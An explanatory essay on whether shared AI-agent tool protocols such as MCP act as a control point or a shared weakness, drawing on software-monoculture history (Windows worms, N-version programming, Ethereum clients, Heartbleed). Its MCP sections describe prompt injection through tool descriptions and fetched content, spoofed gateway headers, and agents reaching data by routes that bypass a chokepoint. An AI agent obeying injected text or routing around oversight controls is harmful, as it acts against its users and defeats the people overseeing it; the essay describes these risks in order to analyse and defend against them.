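# Common Protocols for AI Agent Tools as a Control Point and as a Shared Weakness

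## What an AI integration layer is, and the two claims about it

An AI integration layer is the software and rules that let an AI agent find and use outside tools and data. An agent is an AI system that not only writes text but also takes actions, such as searching a company's files, sending an email, or changing a database record. The language model at its core can only produce text, so another program has to carry out the action the text describes and return the result to the model.

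The most widely used open protocol for this is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024 and gave to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025. *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* (Olvera, 2025) describes its first purpose as letting the desktop version of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, reach local files and a few simple tools. ChatGPT, Gemini and most of the popular coding tools now use it too. Some people in security and AI governance see a layer this common as a good place to set rules for agents and keep records of them. Others expect it to spread a single flaw to everyone who uses it.

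### Why developers wanted a common protocol

If M applications each need to reach N tools, developers have to write and maintain M × N custom connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool implements the protocol once, which takes M + N implementations. Gupta (2025), in *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, gives the example of 10 applications and 100 tools, which need 1,000 custom connectors but only 110 protocol implementations. A developer who adds another tool writes one server instead of ten connectors, and an eleventh application gains access to every existing tool by implementing one client.

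Before MCP, the connectors were custom. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* describes a patchwork of plugins and vendor-specific frameworks in early 2023, with code that often broke when the model changed. David Soria Parra, one of MCP's two creators, says in a16z's *MCP co-creator on the next wave of LLM innovation* that this was a classic problem with a known answer, a protocol. Code editors had already faced the same problem, and the Language Server Protocol addressed it by letting one program supply language features such as error checking to many editors. MCP's designers drew on that protocol.

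The same arithmetic describes how far a fault can reach. With 1,000 custom connectors, a bug in one affects a single pairing of application and tool. Under the protocol, a bug in one tool's server affects 10 pairings, a bug in one application's client affects 100, and a bug in a code library that all 110 programs use affects all 1,000. These counts don't measure how likely each bug is or whether anyone would notice it sooner in shared code.

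### One tool call, step by step

MCP has three roles. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor VS Code. The server is a program that offers tools, and it may run on the user's machine or across the internet. The client is a component inside the host that uses the protocol to communicate with exactly one server, so a host with five servers runs five clients. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and obtaining the user's consent. The host also keeps the full conversation, and servers should not be able to read all of it or see into one another.

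Suppose a user asks about the weather in Oslo, in a host with a weather server attached. The client requests the server's list of tools. For each tool, the reply includes a name, a description in ordinary English, and a schema that formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lets the list vary with the caller's permissions, so a server can hide its editing tools from callers with read-only access. The reply also states how long the client may reuse the list and whether it may share the list between users.

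The host places these descriptions in the model's input, next to the user's question. The model chooses a tool on the strength of what it has read there and writes out a request. Nothing has yet happened outside the host. As Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, explain, the host picks the request out of the model's text and converts it into a protocol message, and at this point it can also check a policy or ask the user before anything leaves. Without its metadata, the message looks like this in the July 2026 format:

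```
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: get_weather

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"location": "Oslo"}}}
```

The top two lines are headers, which repeat the tool's name so that a gateway, a service between agents and tools, can route, count or refuse the call without reading the body. A caller could trick the gateway by naming a harmless tool in the headers and a dangerous one in the body. Servers therefore reject requests whose headers and body don't match, according to the Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026). This check protects the gateway only if the server's operator is honest enough to run it.

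The metadata includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities. Until July, the client and server began with a handshake and maintained a session. Now each request is independent, so any copy of the server can answer it.

The server looks up the weather and returns the result, usually as text. If the call is missing information, the server returns a request for it, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. The host adds the result to the model's input, and the model either replies to the user or calls another tool. One request can take many rounds, as when preparing a user for a meeting, which might require calls to a calendar, a chat service, an inbox and a document store.

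Text from outsiders enters the model's input in this loop through tool descriptions and results. Models cannot reliably tell instructions from data in such text. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in an agent's input that makes the agent follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Those instructions might be in a tool's description or in an email that a tool fetches. Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) says that an injection may leak some data in a simple chat application, but with MCP it could let an attacker run code on the machine.

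The protocol's own remedies are mostly advice. The November 2025 specification, quoted in Kanellopoulos's *Tool Metadata Poisoning*, told developers to distrust tool descriptions unless they came from a trusted server, and stated that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level. The July 2026 text says that a human "should" always be able to refuse a tool call, which in a technical standard is a recommendation that a product may set aside. MCP thus provides a place where a check could go, but whether there is one depends on each host.

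Other conventions have developed alongside MCP. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol from Google for communication between agents. AGENTS.md is a file in a software project that contains instructions for coding agents. Agent skills are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task requires them.

### What can be the same

"Everyone uses MCP" can refer to any of five products or documents that somebody maintains, or to people's similar habits, which have no maintainer.

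| What is shared | Its form in MCP | What one fault or decision reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Dated rules for messages, currently the version of 28 July 2026 | Every program that follows the rules |
| SDK code | Ready-made libraries in ten programming languages | Every program built on the faulty version of one library |
| Registry | Catalogues of servers, official and private | Everyone who installs or updates from that catalogue |
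| Gateway | A service that routes calls, holds keys, applies policy and keeps logs | Every agent whose traffic goes through it |
| Login system | The identity provider that decides who may reach what | Every application that accepts its logins |
| Developers' habits | The same templates, defaults and shortcuts | Every program with the same mistake, even with no code in common |

Each of these can be uniform while the others vary. Two companies can follow the same specification but share no code, if one uses the Python library and the other uses the Go library. A bug in the Python library would then affect only the first company, while a bad rule in the specification would affect both. Registries also differ. Claude's connector directory lists a little over 950 servers, a small fraction of the number in the official MCP Registry, and removing a server from one does not remove it from the other.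 A business might also run a single gateway in front of tools that have little else in common.

Habits are the hardest of the six to repair because every developer who has written the same mistake has to correct it separately, whereas a library's maintainers can publish one fix for everyone to install. AI coding assistants may be making such habits more uniform. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute survey of 177,436 public MCP tools, found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and in 62% by February 2026. Anthropic's Claude Code accounted for 69% of the servers with an AI co-author. If it tends to produce a particular bad shortcut, many unconnected developers will publish that shortcut. The survey did not count such shortcuts, so its figures show only that the conditions for this exist.

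### How widely people use it

Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing of the Agentic AI Foundation* reported just over 97 million monthly downloads of the protocol's Python and TypeScript SDKs in December 2025. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project put downloads of its main SDKs at close to half a billion a month. Gupta, using the package registries' own data, finds about 656 million downloads of the Python and TypeScript SDKs in the 30 days to mid-November 2026. The official Registry listed 64,935 servers on 15 November, up from fewer than 2,000 a year before.

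A download is a machine fetching a copy of a library. Automated build systems may fetch a fresh copy every time they test a program, so one busy project can account for thousands of downloads. In Gupta's monthly series, Python downloads fell from 330 million in August to 230 million in September and then recovered to 292 million, while TypeScript downloads rose throughout. The September drop of nearly a third probably does not reflect an equal drop in Python use.

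Tool calls would be a better measure, but there is little public data on them. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that by August, calls from ChatGPT users had reached 98 times their January level, but it gives no starting number, and ChatGPT is one host among many. Stein also had to use downloads, which don't show whether anyone called the tools. Based on downloads as a rough measure, tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending a payment, grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. This shift matters more for safety than the totals, because a hijacked agent does more damage if it can send payments than if it can only read.

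None of these counts measures concentration, which is the proportion of working agents that run the same version of the same library or send their calls through the same gateway. That is the most important figure for any argument about shared failure.

### A single place for control

A control point, or chokepoint, is a place that many interactions must pass through, where someone can watch, limit or stop them. Microsoft made a clear case for one in its May 2025 plan for MCP on Windows. Windows would send all traffic between clients and servers through a trusted proxy, an intermediary that applies policy and consent rules consistently. The proxy would record what agents do on a user's behalf and give security software "a central point" for detecting and responding to attacks. A registry would admit only servers that meet basic security requirements, and each server would have to declare the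 privileges it needs. Microsoft opened a public preview of its MCP support and on-device registry in November 2025.

Okta, which sells login systems to companies, would put the control point in the identity layer. Its Cross App Access protocol moves access decisions there from individual applications, and Okta says policies can then be "centrally enforced and audited". An administrator would see in one place which agents can reach which applications, and could narrow a permission's scope, meaning the actions and data it covers. Both companies sell what they recommend, which doesn't make the argument wrong but is a reason to look for evidence from working systems.

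Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, reach a similar position from AI governance. Developers train agents to be safe, but the training is imperfect, so Chan and colleagues also want systems outside the agent, much as road safety relies on traffic lights as well as driving lessons. Their main argument is that an agent does harm through its interactions, so whoever can restrict those interactions can limit the harm, whatever happens inside the model. One of their proposals is a separate channel for agent traffic. If a malicious prompt began spreading itself from agent to agent, a service could close the agent channel and leave the human one open.

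A common protocol does not bring these benefits by itself. Jason Keirstead of the security company Simbian described to Olvera a firm in which 100,000 employees' machines all connect to different systems over MCP, and called its ability to trace who did what "a total disaster". The July 2026 specification helps by standardizing the names of the identifiers used to trace a call in one record from the host to the server and beyond, but someone still has to collect and read the records.

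Agents can also bypass the chokepoint. Stein notes that ChatGPT can get into a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser with the user's login, or by running code with an access token. A rule that covers only the Drive tool leaves the other two routes open. Chan and colleagues admit the same weakness in their agent channels, which would miss any agent that used the channels meant for humans.

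### A single flaw for everyone

A monoculture is a population of systems so alike that one flaw can affect most of them. The result is correlated failure, in which many systems fail together from one cause. In *MCP security isn't inevitable*, Stanley traces this risk in MCP to "shared substrates and shared habits". When a protocol becomes popular, thousands of developers copy its best-known implementations and templates, so an attacker no longer needs a new method for each victim. Gaire and colleagues make the same point about prompt injection. Because MCP standardises how tools are presented, a malicious prompt that works against one implementation may well work against many.

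A dominant protocol also attracts scrutiny and shared defences, and can be easier to secure than a thousand private interfaces, so Stanley does not conclude that MCP was a mistake. In Stanley's view, that depends on whether safe defaults spread as fast as the connections do. OAuth, the web standard by which one service grants another limited access, had risky early deployments but improved as its community retired unsafe patterns and wrote compliance tests. UPnP, which lets devices on a home network find each other, spread on the assumption that the home network was safe. That assumption proved wrong, and although careful operators switched UPnP off, most people left it on.

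Chan and colleagues also warn about lock-in. Internet providers use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell one another where to send traffic, but the protocol has no way to verify what they announce. In 2008 a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube within Pakistan accidentally announced a false route and took the site down worldwide. A verifiable version of the protocol has still been slow to spread, partly because providers benefit from switching only once enough others have switched. The strongest advocates of shared infrastructure for agents therefore accept that a bad choice could be very hard to undo.

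So both claims can be true of a single system, but they require different degrees of uniformity across companies. Chan and colleagues observe that an oversight layer, which monitors an agent and lets someone intervene, is useful even if few others adopt it. If a thousand companies used gateways from many different makers, there would be a thousand control points and no monoculture of gateways. If they all rented the same hosted gateway, each would still have its control point, but one outage or one stolen administrator's key could affect them all.

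Which claim better describes a given shared layer depends on four things. The first is whether the shared part was the rules, the code, the catalogue, the gateway, the login system, or only a habit. The second is who could act through it, by pushing out a change or cutting off access, and whether an attacker could gain the same power. The third is how fast the damage spread, and whether the defenders' response travelled by the same route or a slower one. The fourth is what escaped control, either because it never passed through the chokepoint or because the people running the chokepoint could not see it.

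## Windows in 2003 and the arithmetic of shared failure

In September 2003 seven computer security specialists published *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report arguing that the world's reliance on one operating system, Microsoft's Windows, was dangerous in itself. *CyberInsecurity* cited estimates that put Windows' market share between 94% and more than 97%, so the shared part was code on nearly every desktop computer. Much of the later debate about software monoculture consists of replies to this report, including one by a co-author.

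### The case against a single operating system

Geer and colleagues describe two ways an attack can threaten a whole society. It can hit a unique and indispensable machine, such as the one that handles emergency calls, or it can spread uncontrollably from one ordinary machine to the next. A country can station experts around its few indispensable machines, but not around every home and office computer, whose owners are not security experts and do not want to be. The report is therefore mostly about uncontrolled spread, which Geer and colleagues call cascade failure.

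Identical spare machines do not help against a cascade. Two identical servers protect a hospital against a worn-out disk, because the two disks will probably not wear out on the same day, but a worm that can enter one server can enter the other. The spare would survive the worm only if it were a different kind of machine.

Patches were supposed to close the flaws before anyone exploited them. Microsoft had issued 39 by 16 September that year, about one every six days. Many home users did not know how to keep up, and operators of critical systems feared that an untested patch would break something, so known flaws accumulated on working machines. Geer and colleagues also argued that Windows would have 15 to 35 times as many flaws as its competitors. That figure is much weaker because they derived it from code size and a rule of thumb about complexity, without counting any flaws.

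Their main remedy was a rule that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or a government. They also wanted Microsoft to publish its interfaces and offer its Office programs on other systems, so that customers could switch to competitors. They saw little value in splitting Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company, because that would only produce two monopolies.

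The report also briefly addressed the argument for a control point. Geer and colleagues conceded that someone might want Microsoft as "the head of a command structure", able to impose security features on everybody at once, but they feared that it would use those features to lock customers in. Their example was a future "trusted" email program that would connect only to Microsoft's own trusted server.

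The Computer & Communications Industry Association published the report with a hostile introduction of its own. The trade group had warned about software monopolies during the antitrust case against Microsoft, but it said the seven authors had reached their conclusions independently.

### Slammer and Blaster

The year's first big worm, Slammer, began spreading on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. Microsoft had released a patch the previous summer. The worm was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet, so an infected machine could send copies to random addresses without waiting for a reply (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, *Inside the Slammer Worm*, 2003). *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), an earlier analysis by the same team, reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. Within ten minutes Slammer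 had reached more than 90% of the machines it could infect. Many network operators blocked its traffic within the hour, which relieved the congestion but was too late to stop the spread.

Geer and colleagues wrote that Slammer and an earlier worm, Nimda, had attacked millions of Windows computers. Moore and colleagues recorded only 74,856 addresses infected by Slammer in the first half hour. They treat this as a lower bound, but it is a tiny share of the world's Windows machines. Slammer carried no destructive code and caused harm mainly by flooding networks. The effects included cancelled flights, failed Bank of America cash machines and the loss of data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington.

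Slammer complicates the case for diversity in two ways. A company with no vulnerable database could still lose its connection because of infected machines elsewhere on its network link. Attackers had also thought it hardly worth scanning the internet for a program with 20,000 installations or fewer, but Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect that many in under an hour. Splitting the market among more programs would still limit the damage from each flaw, but having few installations would no longer protect a program from attack.

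Blaster fit the report's argument better. It began on 11 August 2003, 26 days after Microsoft published a patch, and it attacked Windows 2000 and Windows XP themselves. Microsoft's later study, Braverman's *Win32/Blaster*, reports that it copied itself to more computers than any earlier malicious software. Estimates of how many vary widely. Monitors on unused internet addresses recorded about 106,000 sources in a day at the peak. Microsoft found more than 16 million infected machines among those that connected to its update service after January 2004, and about 8 million of them used its patch and cleaning tool, according to TechSpot's *Blaster worm could have infected over 8 million PCs*. The monitors could detect only machines whose probes reached them, whereas infected computers connected to Windows Update on their own.

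Windows Update was as uniform as Windows itself, which let one company examine and repair millions of machines. But Blaster's author targeted the service, programming infected machines to flood its address with traffic, which would have cut them off from the repair. The monitors saw little change in Blaster's activity in the month the cleaning tool came out, and a year after the outbreak they were still seeing infected machines on tens of thousands of networks.

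### Geer's dismissal

Daniel Geer, the report's lead author, was chief technology officer of @stake, a security company that did business with Microsoft. The day after Geer presented the report, @stake announced that he was no longer with the company and that the report's opinions did not match its own, according to InternetNews' *Fired or Resigned?*. @stake would not say publicly whether Geer had resigned. HeraldNet's *Critic of Microsoft software loses his job* (2003) reported that both companies denied Microsoft had played any part in his departure.

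An unnamed @stake official told Computerworld, in a story quoted on the Full Disclosure mailing list, that the company had fired Geer because a corporate officer should have known that Microsoft was a client. Chris Wysopal, @stake's director of research, said that the company did not dispute the basic premise about diversity but found the report one-sided. This does not establish that Microsoft applied pressure, but it suggests that a dominant supplier does not need to if the people best placed to criticise it work for its customers and contractors.

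### Replies from security specialists

Bruce Schneier, one of the report's seven authors, returned to the subject in an exchange with Marcus Ranum, a security specialist who had attacked the report in 2003. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) still accepted that one exploit can affect everyone who runs the same software, but he found three flaws in the argument against monoculture.

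Computers with the same operating system have different firewalls, antivirus programs, settings and patches, so they are less alike than the identical potatoes people usually compare them to. A worm called Storm infected between one and ten million machines out of more than a billion possible victims, which is at most about 1%. Running two systems is also expensive because a company needs experts in both, and one system that experts have locked down is safer than two that nobody in the company fully understands. A company can realistically have only two or three operating systems, which is little variety compared with the hundreds of kinds of potato that South American farmers had. An attacker who gets through the weakest of those systems may then be inside the network.

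Ranum's side made some of the same points, according to the summary on Securosis, a security analysts' site: people patch at different rates, and many systems are only loosely connected to one another. Ranum also observed that attackers had been breaking into systems every week for 15 years and the internet still worked. Securosis agreed with the conclusion, but because unrelated programs contain the same types of mistake, such as failing to check the length of an input. Software from many small suppliers would therefore still have many vulnerabilities, and attackers could still break in, though with more work for each victim.

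These replies are good evidence that a monoculture rarely fails completely. They are less convincing about the worst case, because Storm was only one worm. The local differences that stopped it may not stop an attack that uses something every machine accepts, such as a signed update. Schneier himself noted that computers that need to communicate must share standards and protocols, and that several implementations of a protocol are good but having them "won't protect you completely".

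Another reply was that a healthy market would diversify by itself. CITP Blog's *Monoculture Debate*, commenting on a 2004 debate between Geer and Microsoft's Scott Charney, suggested that customers have a reason to switch to less common products because attackers will ignore them. A reader objected that even if three systems split the market evenly, a worm that captured one of them could flood the whole internet. In *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope* (2005), Geer still saw no rush to diversify, and noted that the US Department of Homeland Security had ended up with more than 200,000 desktops, all running Microsoft software. A buyer who switches bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to everyone else.

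### Attacks that diversity stops, and attacks that it helps

Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, argued that the standard warning about monocultures is misleading because it ignores how attackers react to a defence. Their analysis goes back to a workshop in October 2007. The US Air Force was planning to put virtually identical software on all its new desktops and wanted to know the risk. The workshop report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), classifies attacks by what the attacker exploits.

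A configuration attack exploits a setting that an administrator or user got wrong. Identical machines help defenders here, because a few experts can work out one safe configuration and install it everywhere. With a thousand different setups, somebody will almost certainly have made an error. The participants believed most attacks at the time were of this type, though they had no data to confirm it.

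Diversity does help against a technology attack, which exploits a flaw in the program itself, as Slammer did, but the machines need not come from different suppliers. Windows Vista could place parts of the operating system at different positions in memory on each machine, so an exploit that relies on code being at a known position will usually miss and crash the program. This automated diversity keeps the savings of a single product. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reported that Geer took Microsoft's adoption of the idea as "total vindication".

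The protection is only probabilistic, and a crash is still an outage, which is a serious problem for an air force in combat. The techniques also did not cover interpreted languages, in which another program reads and runs the code. Python, the language of many MCP servers, normally works this way.

In a trust attack, the attacker takes over one machine and uses the trust other machines place in it to reach them. Diversity can make this easier, because if a network contains five kinds of machine that trust one another, the attacker can start with the weakest. Schneider recommended giving each machine only the access it needs, so that a break-in at one does not open the rest.

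The workshop also concluded that a successful standard is itself a monoculture, and that running different programs does not protect against a flaw in the standard they share. MCP has a weakness of this type because it puts tool descriptions written by outsiders into the model's input.

Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to go ahead with its identical desktops, but they did not reject Geer's worry. They also advised it to add automated diversity quickly, because attackers who could no longer exploit bad settings would turn to flaws in the common software.

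### Ten designs or one: a worked example

Suppose that 10,000 organisations all use one design, and that each year there is a 2% chance of a flaw that ruins every user. The expected number of victims is 200 a year, but the actual number is zero in 98 years out of 100 and 10,000 in the other two.

If the organisations are instead divided equally among ten designs, each with an independent 2% risk of failure, the expected number of victims is still 200, because each design contributes 2% of 1,000. The chance that at least one design fails is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, so a failure is far more likely than with one shared design. But nearly always only one design fails, with 1,000 victims. The probability that all ten fail together is 0.02¹⁰, or about one in 100 million billion.

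That last number assumes the designs fail independently. If a tenth of each design's risk comes from something common to all ten, such as a bad rule in the specification they follow, the shared risk is 0.2% a year and each design keeps 1.8% of its own. The expected number of victims barely changes, but all ten now fail together about once in 500 years.

A single design also has an advantage, because 10,000 organisations that depend on the same code can pay for much better review of it. If this cuts the risk in the example from 2% to 0.5%, the expected number of victims falls to 50.

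| Arrangement | Expected victims a year | Chance that any design fails | Chance that all 10,000 fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One design, 2% risk | 200 | 2% | 2% |
| Ten independent designs, 2% each | 200 | 18% | Practically zero |
| Ten designs, a tenth of the risk in common | About 200 | 17% | About 0.2% |
| One design after shared review, 0.5% risk | 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The reviewed design is four times better on average, but it is still two and a half times more likely to take everyone down than ten designs with a common fault. To be better on both measures, it would need enough review to bring its risk below the 0.2% that the ten designs share. Popularity does not guarantee such review, as the Heartbleed flaw in a widely used encryption library later showed.

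The worst case should count for more than its share of the average when those hit by a failure depend on those it spared. If one hospital in ten loses its records system, ambulances can go to the other nine, but if all ten lose it on the same morning, the patients have nowhere to go. Repair crews are also limited, which slowed recovery from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. An insurer that can pay 1,000 claims may be unable to pay 10,000. Geer and colleagues similarly wrote that the damage from a wholesale failure depends on what still works afterwards.

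If harm grows with the square of the number of organisations down at once, ten times as many victims means a hundred times the harm. The average yearly harm is then about 500,000 units for the reviewed single design and 409,000 for the ten designs with some common risk, so the order reverses, though not by much. If each victim's loss is separate and repairable, such as a few days of extra work, the average is the right measure and the reviewed design is clearly better.

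The ten designs also need to be in different organisations. Geer's 2005 article assumes that an infection which enters a company spreads to all its machines. If each of *y* users has a probability *x* of letting one in, the company escapes only if every user does:

P(company infected) = 1 − (1 − x)^y

With 5,000 users, the company's risk passes 50% when each user's risk is 1 in 7,200. With 100,000 users, the figure is 1 in 144,000. The same formula works for designs. A company that runs all ten designs on one trusting network has an 18% chance each year that at least one of them lets an attacker in, against 2% with a single design. That 18% is the chance of losing the whole company, whereas among separate organisations it was the chance that a tenth of them would fail.

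### How independent are independent programs?

The example arbitrarily set the shared part of the risk at a tenth. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson measured something close to this shared part when they tested N-version programming. In this method, separate teams write versions of a program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Engineers had already used two-version systems on the Airbus A310's wing flaps and on Swedish railway signals. The argument that the method could make systems very reliable depended on the assumption that programs written independently would fail independently.

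For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss the work with one another. Each received 15 sample inputs for debugging, and each finished program had to pass its own set of 200 tests. The sets differed so that they would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million randomly generated inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th version that had been through several million tests.

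Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

Few of these joint failures required shared code or even the same mistake. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, explain that many came from faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the programs that happened to affect the same inputs. Some inputs were harder than others, and different programmers made different mistakes on them. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later examined the individual faults in detail in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*.

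Diversity was still useful in the experiment. A single version failed on average in 0.07% of cases, while a majority vote among three versions failed in 0.004%, an improvement of about 17 times. With fully independent failures, the improvement would have been nearer 500 times. The benefit might be smaller against an attacker, because the test inputs were random and an attacker can look for the hard ones.

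Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of the method, and several former students disputed the result. They said that Knight and Leveson had used a casual programming process and too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six versions, only one pair of the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical.

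Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because different faults can still make programs fail together, and that the Los Angeles team had published no test of independence. They also pointed out that their programs failed less often than those in the earlier Los Angeles experiments for which figures existed. Their strongest support came from an outside project led by NASA, which produced 20 versions by a method close to the one the critics recommended, ran 921,000 cases, and also rejected independence. John Kelly, one of the critics, had worked on it. Voting still cut the average failure rate in that project from 0.6% to 0.02%. A better process may reduce common failures, but nobody in the dispute had shown that it makes failures independent.

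The old objection to the method was its cost, and language models have changed that. People have begun to experiment again with many programs written to one specification, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). If the same model writes all of them, though, there is less reason than in 1986 to expect different mistakes. How much less is hard to say, partly because researchers do not agree on a baseline. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, ask what it means to say that models agree too often. The 27 programs suggest one difficulty, which is that a group can fail together because its members are alike or because the question is hard. It is also unclear which of these explains the similar mistakes that researchers have found in unrelated MCP servers.

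### Ethereum's separate clients

Ethereum, a public blockchain, or ledger that many computers keep jointly, is one of the few large systems whose developers deliberately maintain several implementations of a single specification. Separate teams write the programs that these computers run. Ethereum's developers call them clients, but they are complete programs, whereas clients in MCP are components. They include Prysm, written in Go, Lighthouse, written in Rust, and Teku, written in Java.

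The people who run these programs, called validators, lock up some of the network's currency, ether, as a stake and vote on which blocks of transactions belong in the ledger. A block becomes final when validators with two-thirds of the total stake vote for it, and after that nobody can reverse it without forfeiting a great deal of money.

This rule sets exact thresholds for client diversity. If a client with 25% of the stake crashes, the remaining 75% can still finalise blocks, and the affected validators lose some income. If the client has 40%, only 60% remains, so the network keeps adding blocks but can't finalise them until enough validators return. After a few failed rounds, the protocol begins to reduce the stake of absent validators until those still voting hold two-thirds of the total.

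A client that accepts an invalid block is worse than one that crashes. If the validators running it held more than two-thirds of the stake, they could finalise the wrong version of the ledger by themselves. Installing a fix and switching back would then lose them part of their stake, because the protocol penalises validators who contradict their earlier votes. A client's share of the stake should therefore stay below one-third so that a crash is harmless, and it must stay below two-thirds so that a false ledger cannot become final. Geer and colleagues proposed their 50% cap without a similar calculation.

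Failures crossed the lower threshold on two consecutive days in May 2023. Finality stopped for about 25 minutes on 11 May and for a little over an hour on 12 May, as the share of stake taking part fell below two-thirds. Prysm and Teku had received valid but outdated votes, and to check them the programs repeatedly rebuilt old states of the ledger until the machines ran out of capacity. Lighthouse handled the same votes without trouble, and users could still make transactions throughout. Different teams had written Prysm and Teku in different languages, yet the same unusual input overwhelmed both, much as in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Diversity among the clients kept the network running, but counting them overstated how independent they were.

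On 4 December 2025, the day after a network upgrade, Prysm was the only client to fail, and it was again rebuilding old states to check outdated votes. Participation fell to about 75%, according to the Prysm team's account. Over roughly four and a half hours, the network missed 248 blocks and validators lost about 382 ether in rewards. The network kept finalizing blocks because Prysm ran on only about a fifth of it.

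At the time, Lighthouse ran on a little over half of the network's computers, Teku on about 14% and Nimbus on about 9%. The thresholds depend on stake, however, and one large operator can control a lot of stake from a few machines. If stake was divided in roughly the same way, an identical fault in Lighthouse would have left less than half of it voting, and finality would have stopped.

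## Web certificates, Heartbleed and the browser makers' power to distrust

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser checks whether the computer that answered belongs to the bank. All the major browsers do this in nearly the same way, and they rely on much the same group of companies to vouch for sites. A mistake by one of those companies can therefore endanger users of every site on the web. This shared reliance also lets a few browser makers shut out a careless company, and they have done so repeatedly.

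### How a browser decides that a site is genuine

A secure website has two mathematically related keys. The private key stays on the site's servers. The public key goes into a certificate, a file that ties the key to the site's name. A certificate authority, usually a company, issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the name, and signs it with its own key.

When a browser connects, the site sends its certificate and signs fresh data to prove it holds the matching private key. The browser checks the name and the expiry date, then traces the signatures back to a root certificate. An intermediate authority usually signs the site's certificate, and a root authority signs the intermediate's. If the root certificate is on the browser's built-in list, the page loads. Otherwise the user gets a full-page warning.

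Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each keep such a list, called a root store, and set rules for the authorities on it through a root programme. Under Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), an authority stays on the list only while its value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk of including it.

The browser does not normally check whether the site hired the authority that signed its certificate. Any authority on the list can therefore issue a certificate that browsers will accept for any site, so a bank that chooses its own authority carefully is still exposed to all the others. The formula for a company that runs ten designs on one trusting network also applies here. If there were 100 authorities, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Site owners can publish a record of which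 authorities may issue certificates for them, but browsers leave it to the authorities to check that record, so an intruder inside an authority can ignore it.

### One bug in OpenSSL

Most web servers use encryption code written by others. In 2014 the two most popular server programs, Apache and Nginx, commonly used a free library called OpenSSL. A version released in March 2012 added a "heartbeat", a message that tests whether the other computer is still connected. The sender includes some data and states its length, and the receiver sends the data back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length. An attacker could send almost nothing, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and get back whatever came next in the server's memory, which could include passwords or the site's private key.

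The OpenSSL project disclosed this flaw, Heartbleed, on 7 April 2014. Nobody had counted the vulnerable sites beforehand, but *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, estimates that they made up between 24% and 55% of the secure sites among the million most popular. The upper limit comes from the share of secure sites that supported the heartbeat, about 60%, of which 91% ran server software known to be vulnerable. The lower limit comes from an earlier survey in which 32.6% of sites supported encryption features that OpenSSL had introduced along with the heartbeat, and 72.7% of those ran vulnerable server software. At least 44 of the 100 most popular sites were vulnerable. Microsoft's web server was not affected, because it used different encryption code.

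Within 22 hours of the announcement, only five of the top 100 sites were still vulnerable, and within 48 hours none were. Among the top million, 11.5% of secure sites were vulnerable two days after the announcement and 3.1% were still vulnerable on 4 June. Nearly all of that improvement came in the first two weeks. Durumeric and colleagues then wrote to the operators of the remaining vulnerable machines. Those they contacted patched at a rate 47% higher than those they had not yet contacted, which suggests that many operators did not know their machines were vulnerable.

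Patching stopped the leak, but a thief who already had a private key could still impersonate the site until its certificate expired. Operators also needed to create a new key, obtain a new certificate and have the authority revoke the old one. Of the sites still vulnerable on 9 April, 73% patched within a month but only 10.1% replaced their certificates. Of those that did, 14% reused the same private key, so fewer than 9% of the original group gained any protection from doing so. Dumitraș (2014), whose figures also cover sites that patched at once, found that after three weeks over 73% of vulnerable certificates had not been reissued and over 87% had not been revoked.

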